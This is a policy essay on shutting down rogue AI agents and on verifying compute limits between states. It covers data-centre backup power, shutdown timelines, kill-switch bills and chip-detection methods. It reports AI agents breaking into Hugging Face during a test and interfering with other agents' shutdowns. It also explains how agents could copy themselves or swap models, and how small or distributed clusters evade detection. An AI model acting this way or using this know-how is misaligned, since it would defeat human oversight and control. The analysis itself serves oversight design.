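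Federal emergency powers over electricity were not designed for shutting down data centres. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the department used it in May 2025 to keep an old coal plant in Michigan open. In 2015 Congress gave the energy secretary further powers for when the president declares a grid security emergency, according to *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*. These might not apply to an AI agent that extorts money from hospitals, since it does not obviously threaten the grid. The department has also let grid operators make data centres switch to their own generators during heat waves (Spotlight PA, 2026), but this keeps the computers running.

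If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic option is to go to court. A judge might eventually order the data centre to be disconnected, but Heatmap News notes that the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Missing legal authority may be a common problem. In *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that about 80 per cent had no usable stop. In four out of five of those, or roughly 780 incidents, engineers could have stopped the system but nobody had clear legal authority to make them. The result depends on what Perez counts as a usable stop, so the exact share matters less than the general pattern.

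Where a suitable law exists, a government can stop a model without cutting the power. In 2026 a US export control order led Anthropic to disable two of its Claude models. Such an order works at the third step of the ladder, because the developer runs the models and obeys. It would not have helped in the white paper's example, where the developer had no control over the agent. Disabling a model also takes it away from harmless users.

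### Data centres that keep running

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had at least four such events since 2024.

- In July 2024 a high-voltage line failed and about 70 data centres switched to backup power. In February 2025 about 40 did the same, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by Christie, in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*.
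- In the summer of 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. The data centres it supplied ran on backup power for several days, Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, writes, citing the state's environment agency.
- In July 2026 a line fault in Ashburn prompted data centres to switch over almost at once, and more than 3 gigawatts of demand left the grid, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026).

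These cases show what would happen if a utility tried to stop an AI system only by opening a breaker, although nobody was trying to stop the computers at the time. The Loudoun fire is the most useful case because it shows that a cluster of sites can run for days without its substation.

How long a data centre can run without grid power depends on its backup equipment. A hypothetical site that draws 30 megawatts might have batteries for ten minutes and diesel for 48 hours. If its generators burn a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, they use 7,500 litres an hour, so the tanks hold 360,000 litres. A tanker carrying 30,000 litres adds four hours.

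| Power on site | How long the computers run after the utility cuts the supply | What else a shutdown order must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries only | 10 minutes | Nothing |
| Batteries and diesel generators | 48 hours, or indefinitely with six tankers a day | The generators and fuel deliveries |
| Gas engines or turbines | As long as the gas flows and the machines work | The generators and the gas supply |

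On-site gas generation is becoming more common. Some developers install gas generators as "bridge power" to run a site until it gets full grid service, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) reports that Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators for a data centre campus in Utah, which is more than the city of Austin's electricity demand.

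A government could not plan on these generators breaking down, although they do break down. Gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks, according to an unnamed source in Carrier Management (2026), and operators have added batteries there to protect the turbines from swings in demand.

### A timeline for one site

Suppose an agent in the 30-megawatt data centre finishes breaking into a group of hospitals on day 0. In the Hugging Face case, the intrusion ended on 13 July and OpenAI says it did not detect it until 19 July, so the example also allows six days for detection. The other times are assumptions.

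| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The agent completes the break-in |
| Day 6 | A hospital notices and calls the authorities |
| Day 7 | Investigators trace the agent to the building |
| Day 8, 9:00 | A judge orders the utility to disconnect the site |
| Day 8, 11:00 | The utility opens the breaker, batteries take over and the diesel generators start |
| Day 10, 11:00 | The diesel runs out, if no tanker has come |

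The agent has had ten days. If it consists of a model of one terabyte, the building's internet connection could send a copy elsewhere in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The copy would still need somewhere to run, which is why the white paper treats the question as a race. A shutdown works only if

time to detect + time to locate + time to get an order + time on backup power < time the system needs to re-establish itself elsewhere

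The left side shows where a government can save time. If the judge addresses the order to the data centre's operator instead of the utility, the operator's staff can stop the generators as well, which eliminates the two days on backup power. A register of sites and a judge on call might cut the time needed to locate the data centre and obtain the order from two days to four hours. Just over six days would remain, nearly all of it spent detecting the intrusion. Spending on intrusion detection would therefore save more time in this example than giving the government new legal authority over utilities.

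Detection will not always be the slowest part. If the hospital had noticed within an hour, the two days of legal work would have caused the longest delay, followed by the generators.

### What an order should tell the operator to do

Colgan and colleagues diagnose the problem without proposing a solution, but their ladder and the timeline suggest how an order to a data centre should work.

1. The operator disconnects the suspect machines from every network. This protects outsiders and prevents further copying. It also preserves what is in the machines' memory, which investigators may need and a power cut would erase.
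2. If the machines are still dangerous, or staff cannot be sure that they have found every connection, the operator cuts power to those machines and leaves other customers running.
3. If nobody can tell which machines are involved, the operator stops the whole hall. Staff first block the generators and batteries, which would otherwise take over automatically.
4. Before a large site goes dark, the operator warns the grid operator.
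5. Someone walks through the hall to check that the machines are off, because an agent that has falsified logs may also have falsified the control screen.
6. The machines stay off until a named official, who has seen the evidence, signs for a restart.

The warning in step 4 matters because a sudden loss of demand can damage the grid as much as a sudden shortage of supply. After the 2024 and 2025 events, which each removed less than 2 gigawatts of demand, a senior manager at the grid operator PJM asked what would happen if 3 or 5 gigawatts were lost. The July 2026 event exceeded 3 gigawatts. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, Owens (2026) argues that policy has to address how data centres behave on the grid as well as what they cost. Shutting down a single 30-megawatt site would not cause this kind of trouble, but ordering a whole cluster to shut down at once could.

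None of these steps should depend on software that the agent could reach, including other AI agents. Researchers who tested 17 models in September 2026 found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, against 8.4 per cent in control runs. Financial Express, which reports the results, stresses that these controlled experiments do not show that today's systems would resist a real shutdown. The results are still a good reason not to let one AI agent control another's shutdown.

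### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* presents it as a response to the breach, but the printed text has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

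| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Those whose development took computing worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates |
| Required abilities | Stop the model running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, shut the system down |
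| Triggers | Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage; hiding a capability, intention or action from monitoring; a loss-of-control scenario |
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Appeal | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours and a ruling within five days, while the order stays in force; a federal appeals court on a petition filed within 60 days |
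| Fines | Up to $2 million a day for most violations, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The department would have 90 days to write the rules. It would have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company would first slow the model down, limit access to it or reduce its computing power, then disable a capability, then suspend the system, and finally shut it down. The company could also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check.

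At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys 50 million hours on H100 chips, or about 7 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Because the bill uses current prices, a developer could use twice as much computing before the bill applied if prices halved. The bill would require the department to update its definitions of the systems and companies covered within 90 days and every year after that, which would give it a regular chance to adjust for falling prices.

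The higher fine would hurt some companies far more than others. A fine of $20 million for each day of delay is about two weeks of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but about 15 per cent of one day's revenue for a company with $50 billion. The larger company might choose to pay for a few days while its lawyers argue the case.

The bill would not have worked in the white paper's example. The firm that runs the rogue agent is mid-sized and would probably earn less than $500 million from it, too little for the bill to apply. The developer is large enough to be covered, but it cannot stop an agent on hardware it does not control. The bill does not let the department give orders to the data centre or the utility. Of the steps on the ladder, it strengthens only credential revocation and model shutdown. Colgan and colleagues make a similar criticism of current proposals in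 general, arguing that they specify who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would do it.

The deadlines are also better suited to slower emergencies. A company has 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. It has to confirm a shutdown "as soon as practicable", with no limit in hours.

### The testing exemption

An event counts under the bill only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exemption makes sense, because testers often try to get a model to resist shutdown, and a company that had to report every case they found might stop looking.

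But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test of their cyber skills. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test, so the department had no power over it. The department could reply that the attack took place outside the test environment, on the computers of a company that had never agreed to take part. The bill slightly strengthens the department's case by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a court would have to decide, probably after the emergency had ended.

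An unreleased model may fall outside the bill for another reason. The bill covers a company if it makes "such technology" available to others, and one reading excludes a model that only the company's own staff use, as is the case for the most capable models in their first months.

Congress could fix both problems with two sentences of legislation. One would end the exemption as soon as a test affects a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. The other would make a company that offers any covered system responsible for its unreleased ones too.

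### Emergency buttons and California's panel

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism but leave the companies to operate it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*. Kennedy compares this to the safety shutoff on a jet ski. But a jet ski stops automatically when its rider falls off, while a company under his bill would have to decide that its own product had become dangerous and then lose money by stopping it.

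IT Pro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the Senate proposal, so the bill has not lost a vote on its merits, although NDTV Profit describes it as rejected. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the federal standards institute, NIST, develop guidelines for controlling AI agents.

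On 20 September, the Indian Express described the AI Kill Switch Act as stalled. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

California may move sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms and for independent bodies to verify those mechanisms on an ongoing basis. Five days later his office named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The order does not specify whether a company or a regulator would activate the shutdown. Its most useful idea is ongoing independent verification, because a mechanism that works on one model may not work on a later one.

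### Britain's refusal

In early September, members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). As a last resort, these powers could have allowed an entire data centre to be switched off, according to an article on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026, *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр*). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed such a power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

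The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere or other countries kept building such models, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument against using the power to keep a technology out of the country, but a poor one against using it to stop an agent that is running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals. Shutting down those machines could end the attack even if the model remained available abroad.

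The government kept adding to the bill, but not a shutdown power. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, by early October it had proposed 64 amendments, and Lord Tarassenko wanted to give the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, powers in law. On 19 October the government tabled a clause on AI and cyber incidents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause's stated purpose is to learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later rules and consultation. Inspectors could help with detection, which takes up most of the days in the timeline, but they could not order anyone to stop.

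| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced 23 July 2026; stalled by 20 September |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The developer | Fast track blocked 16 September 2026 |
| California executive order | Undecided | Signed 18 September 2026; advisers named 23 September |
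| Clement-Jones amendment, UK | The government | Rejected by the government in September 2026 |
| UK government clause | Concerns inspection and testing | Tabled 19 October 2026 |

### Who presses the button

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The House bill names an official and lists the actions, but it is weak on when they would be justified. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which would cover a great many ordinary software faults. The trigger of ten deaths is much clearer, but it applies only after those deaths have occurred.

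A vague trigger gives the Secretary a lot of freedom. An administration that disliked a company could find an unintended goal in almost any of its models, order a shutdown, and let the company's petition expire unanswered, which the bill treats as a refusal. The order must be proportionate and the Secretary must report it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. A better rule would let the Secretary order a shutdown immediately but require a judge's approval to extend it beyond, say, 72 hours. The government could still act fast enough in an emergency, and the company would get a hearing before it lost its customers.

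Leaving the decision to companies avoids that danger. A developer knows its system best and can act without waiting for a court. But it also has the most to lose from a shutdown, so it might refuse. Colgan and colleagues list commercial and legal worries among the possible reasons. The two arrangements can be combined by expecting the company to act first and letting the official step in if it does not.

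IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that when a business uses office software with an embedded AI model, it may also be unclear whether the vendor or the business's head of IT should stop the model. A contract can settle this in advance.

### Hospitals and other dependants

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told IT Pro that workflows could fail overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable, and that a shutdown switch used too aggressively or without clear standards could do economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller firms would suffer most, because many depend on the same few models and cannot afford alternatives.

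The harm depends heavily on which step of the ladder is used. Suspending an account affects one customer, while shutting down a popular model affects all its users, though the developer can offer them an earlier version, as the House bill suggests. Cutting power to a shared data centre also cuts off customers who have nothing to do with AI. The hospital whose image analysis the night manager paused would also lose its records system if it kept both in that building.

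To reduce the damage from a shutdown, operators could list the customers whose sudden loss of service would endanger lives, place those customers' systems in a separate hall with its own power, and test whether they can switch to another site. A judge could also use the list to see what harm an order would cause. Even with these preparations, a shutdown could do harm, and an official who has to choose between letting an attack on several hundred organisations spread and cutting off one hospital will need the facts within minutes.

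The opposite mistake is to rely on a shutdown power that no one has tested under realistic conditions. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, written by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that the known incidents came from wrong settings and poor boundaries, and that no emergency power would have prevented them. It recommends instead that companies know which credentials and network paths each agent can reach, and be able to revoke them without disturbing anything else.

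This is good advice about the first two steps of the ladder, but ending an incident is different from preventing one. The same article mentions more than 2,000 malicious packages that researchers say OpenAI's agents uploaded to a software library in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Better boundaries might have prevented both the uploads and the attack. But once the boundaries had failed, it would have been useful to have someone who could stop the agents in May.

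A certificate that a company's switch works could also make regulators less careful. Engineers can easily show that a switch stops a cooperative model during office hours. A more convincing drill would be unannounced and at night, with the usual engineer absent, false information on the control screen, and an outside observer timing the shutdown.

### Attacks on the switch

A central off switch attracts attackers, just as the signing key for chip licences would. In 2024 HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warned that kill switches in chips could give hackers "a juicy target". An attacker might also be able to trigger a shutdown without breaking into anything, by impersonating the Department of Homeland Security on the telephone.

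A shutdown carried out by people in the building is harder to attack on a large scale than one triggered by a remote signal. An order could require approval from two officials, and staff could confirm it by calling back on a number they already have. Each check might take ten minutes, which is little compared with the days in the timeline. The remaining danger is a bribed or frightened employee, who could affect only one site.

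### When copies run elsewhere

Shutting down a data centre is unlikely to stop a system that can establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device. Their white paper covers the cases where people can still act in time.

Copies can also exist before anything goes wrong. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it without the developer's involvement, and a shutdown order in one country has no force in another. Even if officials know where every copy is running, they have to stop all of them. If a system runs in 20 data centres and each shutdown independently works 95 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping every copy is only 36 per cent. If each shutdown works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance is 98 per cent.

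An agent also doesn't always need a copy of its model to keep running. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the small program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can send the same instructions to another company's model. Nguyen says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run almost anywhere, so only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop the agent.

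He is right about the guarantee, but even an imperfect stop may be useful to a government. A harness needs a model, and each commercial provider can refuse to supply one if the providers share information about the accounts and patterns of use involved. If the agent then has to use a weaker model, it may do less damage. A provider that warns its competitors within an hour could do more to limit such an agent than a utility that cuts power to the building where the agent started.

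## Verifying control of computing infrastructure between states

A provider's warning to its competitors may never reach a rival country's data centres, and no government can lawfully cut power on another country's grid. Many countries have AI chips and copies of the models that run on them, and China also makes chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build up a domestic supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

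States also fear that a rival will exploit their restraint. Even if the United States and China both preferred that nobody train a certain dangerous kind of model, each would be worst off if it held back while the other went ahead, so neither would stop on the other's word alone. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Verification would let each side check the other. It has to catch a serious violation early enough for the other side to respond, though it need not catch every violation.

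*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, gives the most useful overview of how this could work. It divides verification into three tasks: keeping new chips inside the verification system, finding hidden ones, and making sure that monitored sites do nothing forbidden. It also compares eight proposals, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), which sets out six layers of verification.

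### Declaring and counting

The parties first have to agree on a limit and on what each must declare. Four of the eight proposals cap the computation a developer may use to train a model, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Existing law offers little help with checking such a limit. Ansari points out that the EU, the US (under an order since revoked) and Britain all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to confirm them.

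New chips are easier to count than existing ones because every advanced AI chip passes through a few factories. The supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could follow each chip from production to installation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, since in the worst case the parties could halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. The proposals from Harack's and Baker's teams both include production tracking and a register of chip locations. Random checks would then test the declarations, as they would within one country.

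Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would then have about a million chips. That many H100s would draw more than a gigawatt, and a violator would need far fewer.

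### The footprint of 10,000 and 100,000 chips

A verifier who suspects an undeclared site can look for its electricity supply and cooling. Every eight H100 chips draw 10.2 kilowatts, nearly all of which leaves the servers as heat. The figures below assume that cooling and electrical losses add 20 per cent to the site's demand.

| | 10,000 H100 chips | 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the servers | 12.75 MW | 127.5 MW |
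| Power for the whole site | 15.3 MW | 153 MW |
| Electricity per day | 367 MWh | 3,670 MWh |
| Air-cooled chillers, at 1.2 MW of heat each | 11 | 107 |
| Or water per day, if evaporation removes all the heat | 450 cubic metres | 4,500 cubic metres |
| Floor space | about 2,000 square metres | about 20,000, if it grows in proportion |

The smaller site stands out because it has a row of tall cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The site with 100,000 chips is large enough for a cooling tower to be normal, but it stands out for its number of towers or chillers and for a power supply large enough for a small city.

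Data centres quickly become harder to identify as they shrink below 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site with 1,000 chips would typically use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

Newer hardware makes the search harder because satellites detect heat and equipment, and newer chips deliver the same computing power with less of both. By the speed measure in the November export rule, about 2,900 Nvidia B300 chips match 10,000 H100s. If each B300 draws 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, the servers need only about 5 megawatts.

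### How good the search is

Epoch AI's catalogue is the best public attempt so far to locate large data centres. Epoch AI gathers candidate sites from public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. The catalogued sites house about 3 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent of the world's total. Epoch AI looked only for sites that were big and visible enough to verify, so this share is not a detection rate. Still, most of the chips remain to be found, even though most owners are not hiding their sites.

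The claim that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts comes from a single piece of open research, in which Joshua Clymer built software to recognise them. The software identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

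False alarms matter too. If the software wrongly flagged one large building in a thousand, it would flag a thousand by mistake in a country with a million of them, and inspectors would need other evidence to choose among the flagged buildings.

Electricity records are one source of such evidence. AI chips tend to run day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cold stores also have steady demand. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 of them, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Ansari adds that power data cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the method. The method also needs the local utility's cooperation, which a hostile state can refuse, and it misses sites that generate their own power.

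Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from compressors and fans, even those underground, but they have to be close to the site, so they can only check sites already under suspicion. Whistleblowers and human intelligence may be the best way to find small sites, although these have few employees who could talk.

All of this assumes that owners are not trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that owners who do try could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret, though they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

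### Low limits and scattered training

The limit in the agreement determines whether a hidden site of a given size matters. The next table shows how long H100 chips would take to reach three possible limits if they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 10 months | 80 years |
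| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Whether satellites can help verify an agreement depends largely on where it sets the computing limit. To exceed a limit of 10^27 operations, a violator needs something like 100,000 chips for most of a year, and a site of that size is hard to hide. A container with ordinary air-conditioning is enough to exceed a limit of 10^24.

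The limit has to fall over time, as a registration threshold does, because software improves. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10^27 would have to drop to about 10^24 within ten years to keep covering the same models. Some earlier training runs were small enough to escape notice. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

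Distributed training is the other trend that helps a violator. Newer low-bandwidth methods reduce the exchange of data that slows training across distant sites. Ten sites with 100 chips each, running at half the usual efficiency, would reach 10^24 operations in about two months. None of them would look unusual from above, so detection from the air is nearly useless at low limits. But the sites would have to send data over outside connections that an intelligence agency might monitor, whereas a single site keeps that traffic on its internal network. More sites also require more purchases and more staff, which could also help reveal the chips.

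This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks do. Tracking new chips would help, because if none could go missing, the parties would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Any chips they missed would gradually wear out, though better software could make them more dangerous in the meantime.

### Inside a declared site

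At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but have to find out what the chips are being used for. The Harack and Baker proposals both combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measuring devices on and beside the chips, staff interviews, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place the inspectors choose. Harack and colleagues would also restrict how fast chips can exchange data, which allows the chips to run finished models but makes it hard to train large ones. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors repeat part of a declared training run.

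1. The operator saves snapshots of the model during training and records the data and settings used between them.
2. The operator gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each snapshot and record, so that nobody can change them later.
3. The inspectors pick a stretch of the training at random and repeat it on chips that both sides trust.
4. The result should match the next snapshot, apart from small rounding differences.

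A match supports the operator's account of that job but gives no information about other jobs on the same chips. To detect those, inspectors need an independent measure of total activity. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips draws 12.75 megawatts, and its declared jobs account for 8 megawatts. The remaining 4.75 megawatts could run about 3,700 chips at full load. Idle machines may use some of that power, so inspectors would ask for an explanation before accusing anyone.

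Software that classifies computing jobs from power and network signals could help with verification. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work, and it becomes less accurate when training is spread over several providers. Ansari also finds that treaties depend most on the mechanisms that are least ready, such as counting computation on the chip.

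Occasional inspections would not be enough to enforce a low limit on computation. Ten thousand chips can perform 10^24 operations in three days, so monthly inspections could easily miss an entire run. The strictest proposals therefore call for continuous monitoring.

Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless consider this task solvable, because inspectors who cannot tell what a chip is doing can have it switched off and check that it stays off. As a last resort, the operator can shut down the whole site from one point. Even within one country, backup power and unclear legal authority complicate this. Between countries, the bigger problem is that the site is on the territory of a state with its own police and soldiers. If that state refuses, foreign inspectors can report that the machines are running but cannot stop them. The paper does not explain how the US and China would check each other's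 enforcement, or assess sovereignty.

### Responding to a breach

*How to Catch a GPU* also doesn't cover what happens after a violation is detected. A working agreement needs to specify the response, and a sensible order would be to request an explanation, inspect the site by a fixed deadline, switch off the suspect chips under supervision, and then cut off the state's supply of new chips. The deadline should be shorter than the time the suspect chips would need to finish a forbidden run. If the limit was 10^24 operations, a state that disputed access for 30 days could complete such a run on 1,000 chips before inspectors entered the site.

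The threat to cut off supplies would be much stronger against China than against the US, because the factories and the makers of their equipment are mostly in countries allied with the US. China has different leverage through rare earths and other critical minerals, whose supply still worries the US, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). An agreement could also release the other parties from their limits after a serious breach, but that would increase the danger if the danger is the technology itself.

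### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed strict proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). The institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, limit further training of a finished model to 10^23, and require monitoring of runs from 10^22 upwards.

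Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's draft would require chips to be gathered into monitored sites, starting with clusters that have the computing power of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a cluster just below that threshold could do little harm by itself. Inspectors, cameras and other devices would monitor the chips, and any hardware whose use could not be verified would stay switched off. The draft would also cap chip production, halt production at factories that inspectors cannot track, and monitor where AI researchers work.

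Sovereignty is the most obvious objection. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost about $640,000 at $40,000 a chip. Universities, banks, hospitals and armed forces own machines like that, and they would have to move them to sites where outsiders could watch. Governments have accepted inspectors at nuclear plants, but those inspections affect few businesses. Defenders can answer that the alternative could be far worse than an intrusive inspection, but that will persuade only governments that already share MIRI's view of the danger.

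The draft's low limits also create an enforcement gap. Its monitoring starts at 16 chips, but open research suggests that satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000 or more. A hundred hidden chips could break the ban within ten months. Whistleblowers and purchase records would have to close most of that gap. Looser limits such as 10^27 would be much easier to enforce, but MIRI worries that they would permit the models it wants to prevent.

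Concentration of power is the hardest objection to answer. Whoever ran the monitored sites would decide which companies, universities and countries could do serious AI work, and could switch off their machines. Koopmanschap and Barten count the single shut-off point as a safety feature, but it would attract attackers and ambitious governments. Leaving each site with its host country and requiring several states to approve a restart or a new training run would spread the power but slow decisions. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify who would operate the system or who would settle disputes.

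### Who directs the site

Even a complete version of these checks would provide little evidence about human control. The evidence in this table gets weaker from top to bottom.

| What a verifier wants to know | Main evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are | Production records, declarations, random checks | Good for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| Where they are | Satellites, location checks, visits | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
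| How much power they use | Meters and separate sensors | Good where the host cooperates |
| What they are computing | Repeated training runs, job classifiers | Promising, but largely untested against deceit |
| Whether people or AI systems direct the work | Interviews with staff, at most | No established method |

*How to Catch a GPU* sorts the measures in the eight proposals into 34 categories, none of which is designed to answer the last question. Prior approval of a training run comes close, but it shows only that an authority agreed to the run. An AI system could still have planned the run and written the application. Inspectors at the night manager's data centre could confirm that the site cut its demand by 30 megawatts when the grid operator asked, without learning that software chose which jobs to pause.

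An agreement on chip numbers would still support human control, because it would limit how much hardware an escaped AI system could use unnoticed. But a state could comply fully while letting AI manage all its declared sites.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to any verification. Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, within the two countries' trade consultations. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes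 the subject of the dialogue as AI's risks and benefits, and mentions neither chips nor inspections.

The incident channel could eventually help with the first response to a suspected breach, when one side asks the other for an explanation, though each side would learn only what the other chose to report. InfoCom notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not make clear which incidents would trigger the channel or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notification and probably technical staff to run the channel.

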